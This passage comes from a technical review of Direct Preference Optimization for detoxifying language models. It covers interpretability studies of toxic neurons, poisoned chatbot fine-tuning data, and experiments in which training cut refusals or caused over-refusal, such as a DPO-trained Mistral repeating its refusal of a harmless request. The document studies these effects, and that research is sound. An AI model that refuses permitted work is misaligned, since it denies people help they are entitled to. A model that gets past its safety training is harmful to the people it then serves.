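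GLOSS's lead may be exaggerated, because the method picks its targets with a list of obscenities and Detoxify is very sensitive to single offensive words. In one of the paper's examples, the unmodified Qwen3-14B tells someone to get their head out of their "ass" and scores 0.855. The edited model writes "posterior" instead and scores 0.011. That is a 78-fold drop, which probably overstates how much milder the reply would seem to the person receiving it.

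Two simple alternatives in the same study beat DPO on at least one model. Starting the prompt with an instruction to be responsible lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.343, compared with 0.392 for DPO. Having the model check its own output, retry up to three times and then refuse beat DPO on all six models. However, refusals count as non-toxic, and the study did not measure over-refusal.

### DPO combined with a decoding method

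Developers can also combine DPO with a method that acts while the model is writing. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by predicting next tokens from the model's intermediate layers. It finds the layers that differ most between safe and unsafe text and uses them to lower the probability of tokens that look unsafe.

Dong and colleagues test mainly on SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's safeguards. The prompts are fixed, so nobody adapted them to the trained models. The score is the share of replies that a classifier judges safe, and it mostly reflects how often a model complies with harmful requests. Dong and colleagues do not report where their preference pairs came from.

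| Method | Llama 2 7B chat, uncensored | Qwen2-7B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36.0% | 42.1% |
| DPO | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| DSCD | 49.7–50.9% | 56.3–57.9% |
| DPO and DSCD | 60.8–61.2% | 54.0–58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 56.4% |

The ranges cover two versions of DSCD, one of which saves time by always treating the same layer as the toxic one. On the Llama model, whose safety training had been removed, DPO and DSCD together did better than either alone. On Qwen2, adding DPO made little difference to one version of DSCD and lowered the score of the other. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, did better than DPO on both models, but it cut the Llama model's fluency score from 6.85 to 4.29, while DPO raised it slightly, to 6.99.

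Dong and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o as the judge, and Qwen2 again improved, from 36.7% to 48.8% with DPO and to between 55.6% and 58.4% with DPO and DSCD combined. Their GPT-4o figures for the uncensored Llama model can't be used to check the earlier results, because the scores for the combined methods are identical to the first classifier's and the starting scores are identical to those listed for a different Llama model.

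### Chatbots trained on untrusted conversations

In all these studies, the model's toxicity came from earlier training. Fine-tuning a chatbot on conversations from a web forum may add more. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Optimus* by making 30% of a fine-tuning dataset toxic. When they gave the resulting LLaMA-2-Chat model toxic conversations to continue, 50.8% of its replies were toxic, compared with 8.8% after fine-tuning on clean data.

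The defence first uses a classifier to flag toxic replies in the dataset, then replaces each one with a polite synthetic reply. The chatbot trains on the repaired conversations. In the last step, DPO reuses each pair of replies, with the polite one as preferred and the flagged one as rejected.

The table shows how often each of two classifiers flagged the chatbot's replies as toxic at each stage. The synthetic replies were written to fit each conversation.

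| Treatment of the training data | OpenAI's moderation service | LLaMA-2-Chat as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Delete flagged replies | 38.0% | 28.2% |
| Replace flagged replies | 27.5% | 7.1% |
| Replace them, then run DPO | 15.4% | 1.2% |

Replacing the replies accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity, but DPO removed a large part of what was left. This is encouraging, because much of the remaining toxicity presumably came from replies that the classifier had missed, which were not in the preference pairs. DPO seems to have generalised to them from the replies it had. It did not fully make up for the weaker classifier, since 15.4% is still well above the 8.8% for clean data. Perplexity also rose, from 4.93 to 6.04 with OpenAI's service.

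Two smaller chatbots didn't need DPO, because replacing the flagged replies had already brought their toxicity rates close to zero. All these rates are probably underestimates, because Cheruvu and colleagues tuned their grading classifier to avoid false alarms, and in its own test it caught only about 60% of toxic replies.

### Other languages

DPO pairs are usually in English, but the reduction in toxicity seems to carry over to other languages. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained a multilingual model, mGPT, on English pairs only. Across 17 languages, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Refusal training has carried over poorly by comparison, as Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in a 2023 experiment with translated requests.

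They found similar transfer in BLOOM, Llama 3 and Aya-23. Transfer was stronger between languages in which the model represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, so a language that the model handles poorly is likely to benefit less. These are 2024 models, and newer comparisons add little evidence on this transfer. Duan and colleagues, for example, used only the English prompts from a test set that covers 17 languages.

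### Developers' own models

DPO is also a common step in building general-purpose models, but developers rarely use it just to remove toxicity. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, an open model family from 2025, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Many of its preference pairs contrast a stronger model's reply with a weaker model's, mainly to improve reasoning and general quality. The finished model's safety score is therefore weak evidence of DPO's effect on toxicity.

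Meta likewise listed DPO among the methods it used to turn Llama 3 into a chat assistant. Zhao and colleagues found that the 8B version of that assistant had an average worst toxicity score of 0.277, compared with 0.347 for the base model. Applying DivDetox to this assistant lowered the score to 0.095 but raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.2. General preference training had evidently left a lot of toxicity that more specific preference pairs could remove.

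### From one reply to a conversation

A continuation of 10 or 20 tokens is roughly 7 to 15 words, so a test that short can miss toxicity in a reply that starts politely and turns nasty in its second sentence. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested continuations of 1,000 tokens, but only for the unmodified GPT-2 and their own method. The Optimus tests are closer to a conversation because the chatbot is given earlier turns, some of them hostile, but each test still scores only one reply.

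Small failure rates also add up over many replies. After DPO, Llama-3-8B wrote at least one toxic ending in 25 attempts for 12.7% of prompts, which implies that on average at least about 1 in 185 endings was toxic. If an agent produced toxic replies independently at that rate, a thread of 50 replies would have about a 24% chance of containing at least one.

An agent's replies in a real thread depend on its earlier messages, because it reads them before writing the next. One insult can make another more likely, and a test that clears the context after every prompt cannot detect this.

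## What does DPO change inside the model?

DPO could make a model less toxic by destroying its capacity to produce insults, or by leaving that capacity in place and making insults less likely. Replies to single prompts would look the same in both cases, so testing them can't show which happened. The difference could matter for an agent, because its context changes with every turn, and a model that can still produce insults might do so in a context unlike any in the training pairs. Researchers who have looked inside DPO-trained models agree that the capacity survives, but disagree about which parts of the model suppress it.

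### Neurons, probes and patching

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to calculate an update, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the total with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more probable. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers.

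A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. The MLP consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron has a key vector *k*, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream *h*, and a value vector *v*, which it adds to the stream:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

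The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation, which is large when the stream matches the neuron's key. When the match is negative, the function *f* returns a small negative number instead of zero. Newer models such as Llama calculate the activation a little differently, but the sum works the same way.

A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. If *e* is a token's stored vector, a neuron with activation *m* and value vector *v* multiplies that token's odds, relative to a token it doesn't affect, by exp(*m* × (*e* · *v*)). With *e* · *v* at 0.5 and an activation of 2, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. Researchers can therefore list the tokens each neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

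To find such neurons, researchers need a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to toxicity. They get it from a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the stream by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights that best separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and the vector of these weights is the direction.

A probe can show that the residual stream contains information about toxicity, but the model's output might not depend on that information. Activation patching tests for this dependence by replacing some of one model's activations with another's and observing how the output changes. If copying the activations of a few neurons from the DPO model into the original model reduces toxicity as much as DPO does, the changes in those neurons are enough to produce the effect.

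### The toxic neurons remain

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a toxicity probe to study GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They trained the probe on most of a Jigsaw set of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. They then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Subtracting a scaled copy of just one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

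The preference pairs used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own most likely text. The rejected one came from steering GPT-2 towards toxic text with PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's activations during writing so that a classifier, here the probe, rates the output as more toxic. This gave 24,576 pairs, although training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs.

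DPO lowered the Perspective toxicity score on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Before training, the most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. After training, it was "work", but the swear word was still the third most likely.

The parameters had hardly changed. Lee and colleagues compared each one before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Every result was above 0.99, including those for the toxic value vectors. However, the toxic neurons' average activations were lower after training on the same prompts.

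The explanation is a change in the residual stream that reaches those neurons. At layer 19, DPO had moved the stream in much the same direction for every prompt, away from the region that activates the toxic neuron there. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to tiny changes in the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed the opposite way, but most of the neurons were inactive, so their activations were slightly negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction. In an invented example, a neuron with an activation of −0.1 and a change of −0.02 would add 0.002 to the stream in the direction of the offset, and 10,000 such neurons would add 20.

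Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the capacity for toxicity rather than removing it. As evidence, they restored the trained model's toxic behaviour to about its original level.

The near-identical parameters are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and trained for about 1,500 steps (about 6,000 pairs in batches of four). Their optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a typical parameter could have moved by only about 0.0015. Almost any training with these settings would have left the parameters nearly unchanged. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the changes small, but they did not test this by training a version without the penalty.

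Another limitation is that the same probe steered the generation of the rejected replies and identified the toxic neurons, so training pushed the model away from text that the probe had helped to produce. Preference pairs built from real insults written by people might change the model differently.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

A later study by Yang and colleagues, including Lee, found the first explanation incomplete. They trained four models with DPO, apparently on the same pairs, and measured how much of the improvement came from the toxic neurons, which they defined in two ways. The broader set was the 256 neurons closest to the probe's direction in each model. The narrower set contained only neurons with a toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most, as judged by GPT-4o.

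They then patched each pre-DPO model by setting the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, the narrower set contained only seven of about 459,000 neurons. DPO had lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but patching the seven neurons lowered it only to 0.491, about 2% of DPO's reduction. The table gives the results for the broader set. Its last column shows the toxicity score after patching a much larger collection of neurons, which the next part explains.

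| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Toxic neurons explain between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The share is highest for GPT-2 Medium, the only model in the earlier study, so Lee and colleagues based their explanation on the model that fits it best. The GPT-2 scores from the two studies are not comparable because they come from different classifiers. Mistral has two reported scores after DPO, and using the other one, 0.221, would put the toxic neurons' share for that model at 18%.

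### Opposing shifts and four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron pushes the residual stream towards toxicity. This contribution is m × (v · w), where *w* is the probe's direction. DPO lowered the contribution of between 52% and 58% of the neurons, depending on the model, and raised it for the others. Within each layer, the decreases and increases largely cancelled, leaving a small net reduction.

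Many of DPO's changes would evidently have made the models more toxic on their own, but other changes outweighed them. Patching only the neurons whose contributions to toxicity had risen increased GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.853, and Llama's from 0.496 to 0.536.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with lower contributions into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training.

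| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO on activation | Share of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | Share in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 25.5% | 50.9% |

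The explanation by Lee and colleagues covers only the neuron group in the first row. Patching that group alone lowered Llama's toxicity score only to 0.488, while patching all four groups lowered it to 0.278, which is 85% of DPO's reduction. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, patching all four groups reduced toxicity by more than DPO did, because the patch leaves out all the neurons that DPO had changed in ways that increased toxicity.

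The four groups are also less of a discovery than they seem, because sorting neurons by two directions and two signs always gives four groups, whatever the training did. The value vectors barely change, so a neuron's contribution can fall only if its activation changes in the direction shown in the table. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how closely a neuron matched the probe and how far its activation shifted, and they describe the shifts as largely random. The even split in Llama is about what chance would produce. The split in GPT-2 Medium is uneven mostly because 87% of its neurons already had negative activations before DPO.

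DPO's effect is spread over very many neurons, most of which have no obvious connection to toxic words. The earlier explanation still has some value, because in every model except Llama the neurons with the largest individual reductions mostly belonged to the first group.

The sorting also treats toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, roughly corresponding to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another. A neuron that makes swearing less likely could therefore make another kind of toxic language more likely.

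### A smaller set of neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a more concentrated effect. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO, using preference pairs about harmlessness in general. They ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed, regardless of any connection to toxicity. Patching the top 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of each model's total) recovered over 90% of DPO's safety improvement on their main test. Patching 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

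On a harder set of harmful requests, the patch recovered less of DPO's safety improvement. A separate model scored the replies, with lower scores being safer. Llama 2's score fell from 5.0 to −8.0 with the patch and to −11.0 with DPO itself, so the patch recovered about 81% of the improvement.

These neurons don't promote toxic words either. The ones Chen and colleagues examined promote tokens such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a few swear-word neurons can't explain DPO, but 5% of neurons is still far fewer than half.

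The two studies may not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues used a form of training that could only rescale activations, so the effect had to appear in the activations, and they patched in the trained model's activations separately for each token. Yang and colleagues changed the parameters themselves and patched in one average activation for each neuron, which loses how the neuron's response varies with context.

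### Changing the activations without training

If DPO works through many small shifts, making those shifts directly should have the same effect. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing activations by 1% as the model wrote, lowering them for neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raising them for neurons whose vectors point away. The table compares DPO with editing the 55% and the 80% of neurons that best match the probe in either direction. F1 is the word-overlap score, where higher is better.

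| Model | DPO toxicity | DPO F1 | 55% edited, toxicity | 55% edited, F1 | 80% edited, toxicity | 80% edited, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.123 | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.045 | 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.223 | 0.125 | 0.202 | 0.038 | 0.179 |

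The milder setting beat DPO on three models and tied on Llama, and the stronger one beat it on all four. Both settings gave lower F1 than DPO on every model, by 8% to 20% at the stronger setting. On Llama, however, DPO raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, which roughly doubles perplexity, while the milder edit raised it only to 1.96. Because the two quality measures conflict, a developer choosing between DPO and the edit would want people to read the replies.

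The edit's lead on toxicity may also be exaggerated, because the probe that guides the edit and the Detoxify classifier that scores the result were both trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The edit therefore pushes the model in a direction closely related to what Detoxify measures.

Another version, which needs no labelled comments, replaces the probe with the average stored vector of five offensive words minus that of five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". On Llama, the milder setting gave a toxicity score of 0.318, worse than DPO's 0.241.

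### Does DPO make the same change in every context?

The offset that Lee and colleagues found was similar for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect something like this. If two tokens compete to come next, the gap between their log-probabilities is

log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

where *h* is the final residual stream and e⁺ and e⁻ are the stored vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. The quickest way to widen the gap is always to move *h* along e⁺ − e⁻, whatever the context. *MetaSteer* therefore approximates DPO as adding a fixed direction to the stream:

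h after DPO ≈ h before DPO + α × d

Here *d* is the direction and α sets the size of the shift.

This would be a weakness in a hostile conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes an insult whenever the toxic part of its residual stream exceeds 5, and that DPO subtracts 3. Training would lower the toxic part from 4 to 1 in a calm context and from 7 to 4 in a rude one. In a very hostile context it would fall from 9 to 6, and the model would still write the insult.

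But the formula covers only one pair of tokens and small changes, while DPO trains on whole replies. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) suggests that DPO does more than add a constant. Sinha, Garg and colleagues tested six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained probes to identify the preferred reply in a pair from the difference between the two replies' residual streams. After DPO, the probes did worse on Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, even though both models' scores on a conversation test rose slightly.

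A constant shift could not have caused this, because it would be the same for both replies and cancel out in the subtraction. Sinha and colleagues instead found that DPO had rotated some of the directions that the models use to represent information. But their preference pairs were about general quality, and they trained only small additions to the attention parts, so a detoxified model might look different. They also did no patching, so they can't say whether the rotation affects what the models write.

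### Does a surviving capacity make the training fragile?

Lee and colleagues say their result explains why people can get trained models to misbehave. Yang and colleagues add that because DPO makes many small changes throughout the model, a small disturbance anywhere in it might bring the toxicity back. That is plausible, but neither study shows it.

If a model can still represent toxic text after DPO, that is not in itself a fault, because it has to represent insults somehow to moderate a forum or summarise an angry thread. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that the ability to produce harmful text can be weakened separately from the ability to recognise it. Removing about one parameter in 100,000, or fewer, sharply reduced harmful compliance, but the models could still identify harmful requests and explain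 what was wrong with them.

The same study suggests that preference training does more than hide a capacity. Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment on successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. In versions from before DPO, removing parameters worked mainly by making the model refuse, and it stopped working when they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, it reduced harmful replies even with refusal disabled. By then the harmful capacity was easier to separate from the model's other abilities. The experiment mostly tested help with harmful requests, although hate speech was one of the categories. OLMo's DPO pairs were mainly about reasoning and general quality, so it is unclear what in the training caused the change.

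Spreading an effect over many neurons could make it more robust. If a disturbance pushes neurons in random directions, most of the pushes cancel, so an effect that depends on 200,000 neurons should survive better than one that depends on seven. But pushes in the same direction add up. This might happen in a hostile conversation, if each insult in the context moves the residual stream back towards the region that DPO moved it away from. Whether the training holds would then depend on the size of that push relative to DPO's shift.

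Later training to make a detoxified model more helpful could also unintentionally undo some of the detoxification. Chen and colleagues found that training for safety and training for helpfulness rely on many of the same neurons but need them to activate differently. When they replaced the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons in three safety-trained models with those from helpfulness-trained models, all three became more helpful and less safe.

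*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that when DPO teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, nearly all of the signal throughout training comes from the first few tokens of the reply. If the same holds for insults, DPO would mainly teach a model to start politely, and would do less to stop a reply that has already turned hostile. It may not hold, because refusals differ from harmful answers from the first word, while a civil reply and a rude one can begin in the same way. The training signal for insults might therefore come later in the reply.

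Restoring toxicity in the first study required access to the model's parameters, whereas a hostile participant in a thread can only add text, so that result is not good evidence about conversations either. Both toxicity studies measured activations over 20-token continuations of single prompts. Neither tested whether the toxic neurons become more active as insults accumulate over several turns of an argument.

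## Can the training make behaviour worse?

DPO can make a model behave worse, and the clearest cases involve refusals. In one experiment, training meant to make two chat models refuse harmful requests made them refuse far fewer. In another, such training made eight models refuse many harmless requests as well. The results depend heavily on which replies the developers pair, so pairs built from insults could cause the same problems.

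### Where the lost probability goes

As the earlier example showed, the DPO loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected replies become less likely. Other replies must then gain the probability that these two lose. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

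The first test used one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say. After a short round of supervised training on the answers, DPO trained the model on a single prompt for 100 steps, with beta at 0.1. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Fall in preferred answer | Answers that gained |
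|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", then "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but "yes" or "Yeah" in some runs |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but "Maybe", "No" or "Never" in some runs |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |

In the last row, the displacement is large but harmless, because the probability moved to other spellings of the same word. In the first row, the model briefly learned the opposite of the intended behaviour. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". A developer who stopped training early would have kept the reversal. IPO, the variant with a fixed target margin, produced a similar reversal in OLMo.

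This happens because of the vectors that the model stores for its tokens. The quickest way to widen the gap between two tokens' scores is to move the final residual stream along e⁺ − e⁻, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. This also changes every other token's score, by an amount that depends on how well that token's vector matches that direction.

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers. The first runs from disagreement (negative) to agreement (positive), and the second measures emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), and training moves the stream by that amount.

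| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| "Never" | (−3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| "Yes" | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely, so the loss has improved. But both words express disagreement, and the subtraction cancels most of what they share. "Never" expresses disagreement more strongly, so moving away from it means moving towards agreement.

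The same thing can happen with real vectors, which have thousands of numbers. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a length of only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one-word answers to a single prompt, the preferred answer never loses probability if training can change only the stored vectors and not the residual stream.

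### Measuring how similar two replies are

For longer replies, what matters is how similar the two replies look inside the model. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each reply, they take the final residual stream from which the model predicts each token, and add these vectors up. With H⁺ as the total for the preferred reply and H⁻ for the rejected one,

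CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

Training raises the preferred reply's probability and lowers the rejected reply's. If the two totals, H⁺ and H⁻, point in much the same direction, lowering the rejected reply's probability also lowers the preferred reply's. The score is H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where the second term measures how strongly the preferred reply reinforces itself. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3, which predicts displacement, a fall in the preferred reply's probability. If H⁻ is instead (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10, and the preferred reply's probability should rise.

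To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring groups always reduced the probability of their preferred replies more, while training on low-scoring groups increased it. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Raw CHES scores tend to be higher when the rejected reply is longer, so the refusal experiment used a version that corrects for length.

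### Training that reduced refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and about 370 prompts went into training. A judge model labelled the replies, and a refusal was always preferred to a reply that complied. When both replies were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.

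In over 70% of cases both replies were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on prompts held back for testing. Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards.

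Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. One added a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred reply more likely. Another kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. The third used human-labelled replies from other models, always pairing a refusal with a reply that complied.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
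|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on lowest-CHES pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the preferred replies still became much less likely. Presumably the lost probability went to other refusals. Developers should therefore track the log-probability of preferred replies, but treat a fall only as a warning. To find out whether behaviour has got worse, they should read what the model now writes.

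The filter also left only about 18 pairs, and refusals fell again when more than 15% of the data was kept. Dropping pairs in which both replies are of the same kind might work just as well and discard less data, because those pairs tended to have the highest scores. SafeDPO's rule would not do this, since it keeps pairs with two safe replies.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that this failure always happens, and companies have used DPO successfully in many chat models. Razin and colleagues also trained their models fairly aggressively, using the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss.

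Some later work changes the loss or the training procedure. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the gradient that lowers a rejected reply's probability once that reply is very unlikely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL divergence in the original derivation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) favours parameter changes that make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, whereas the DPO loss does not require both.

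### Training that caused too many refusals

Cherednichenko and Klypa found the opposite problem. They gave eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters supervised training on general instructions, then trained them on about 27,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table averages their results over the eight models. Attack success covers four sets of harmful requests. XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal. A judge model scored quality from 1 to 5 on three other tests.

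| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

DPO cut attack success by about 85%, but the models then refused nearly a third of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The refusal rate ranged from 11.1% for Gemma-2 to 45.4% for Mistral. The DPO-trained Mistral refused to explain how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, then repeated its refusal word for word. SafeDPO had the lowest attack success, but some models trained with it wrote such poor replies that the figure means little.

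The preference data probably explain much of the over-refusal. When a request is dangerous, the cautious reply is usually marked as the better one. Unless other pairs mark a refusal as the worse reply to a harmless request, nothing in the training discourages the model from refusing harmless requests too.

Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, separates two jobs that DPO combines. Its loss for one pair is

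L = −log σ( log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) + τ ) + β × R

where

R = log cosh( ½ log[P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] ) + log cosh( ½ log[P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The first part compares the two replies' current probabilities without using the reference model. It has little effect on pairs that the model already gets right, and τ, which is set to 1, makes its effect shrink sooner. The second part, R, is zero when both replies are as likely as under the reference model, and it grows as either probability rises or falls from that level.

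In the earlier worked example, two outcomes had the same DPO loss of 0.287, although the clean reply gained probability in one and lost it in the other. With beta at 0.1, Suan's loss is about 0.44 when the clean reply gains probability and 0.91 when it loses probability, so it penalises the displacement. On Gemma-2, preferred replies lost a lot of probability under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan largely prevented this. But R also resists pushing the rejected reply down, which may be why attacks succeeded about twice as often against the model trained with Suan as against the one trained with DPO.

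The comparison probably favours Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on three of the tests they report, but used published defaults for the other methods. They also list a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for preference training, 40 times the rate in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained only small added sets of parameters, which usually allows a higher rate, but DPO at a lower rate might still have done less damage.

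DPO's quality also collapsed when beta was 0.01, as mentioned earlier. A likely reason is that with such a small beta, a pair's weight falls to 0.25 only at a margin of about 110, compared with 11 in the worked example, so training eases off later. Suan kept its quality at every beta that Cherednichenko and Klypa tried, and moved steadily closer to the reference model as beta increased, though they varied beta on only one model.

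### Pairs in which one reply is easier to learn

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, trace some failures to an imbalance within each pair. They argue that a model may understand one reply better than the other, and then learn to copy or avoid that particular reply instead of learning why people prefer one to the other. Their measure of understanding is

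I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

where H(y) is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and H(y | x) is the same average with the prompt. This "mutual information" is high when the prompt makes the model's predictions much more certain, which is narrower than understanding in the everyday sense.

They calculated it for 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, split the pairs at the median gap between the two replies, and ran ordinary DPO on each half. The imbalanced half produced larger margins between preferred and rejected replies during training, but the balanced half gave slightly better results on separate tests. For Mistral-7B, the share of harmful requests handled safely was 1.28 percentage points higher on the StrongReject test set (about four prompts) and 4 points higher on the harmful prompts in XSTest (about eight prompts). Differences this small are weak evidence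 that imbalance causes the problem.

Balanced DPO (B-DPO) keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to whichever reply has the higher mutual information. If the preferred reply has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight falls from 1 to 0.52 and the rejected reply's rises to 1.48. A scaling factor then keeps the overall strength of the training close to that of DPO. The table shows the share of StrongReject requests that each model handled safely.

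| Model | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% |

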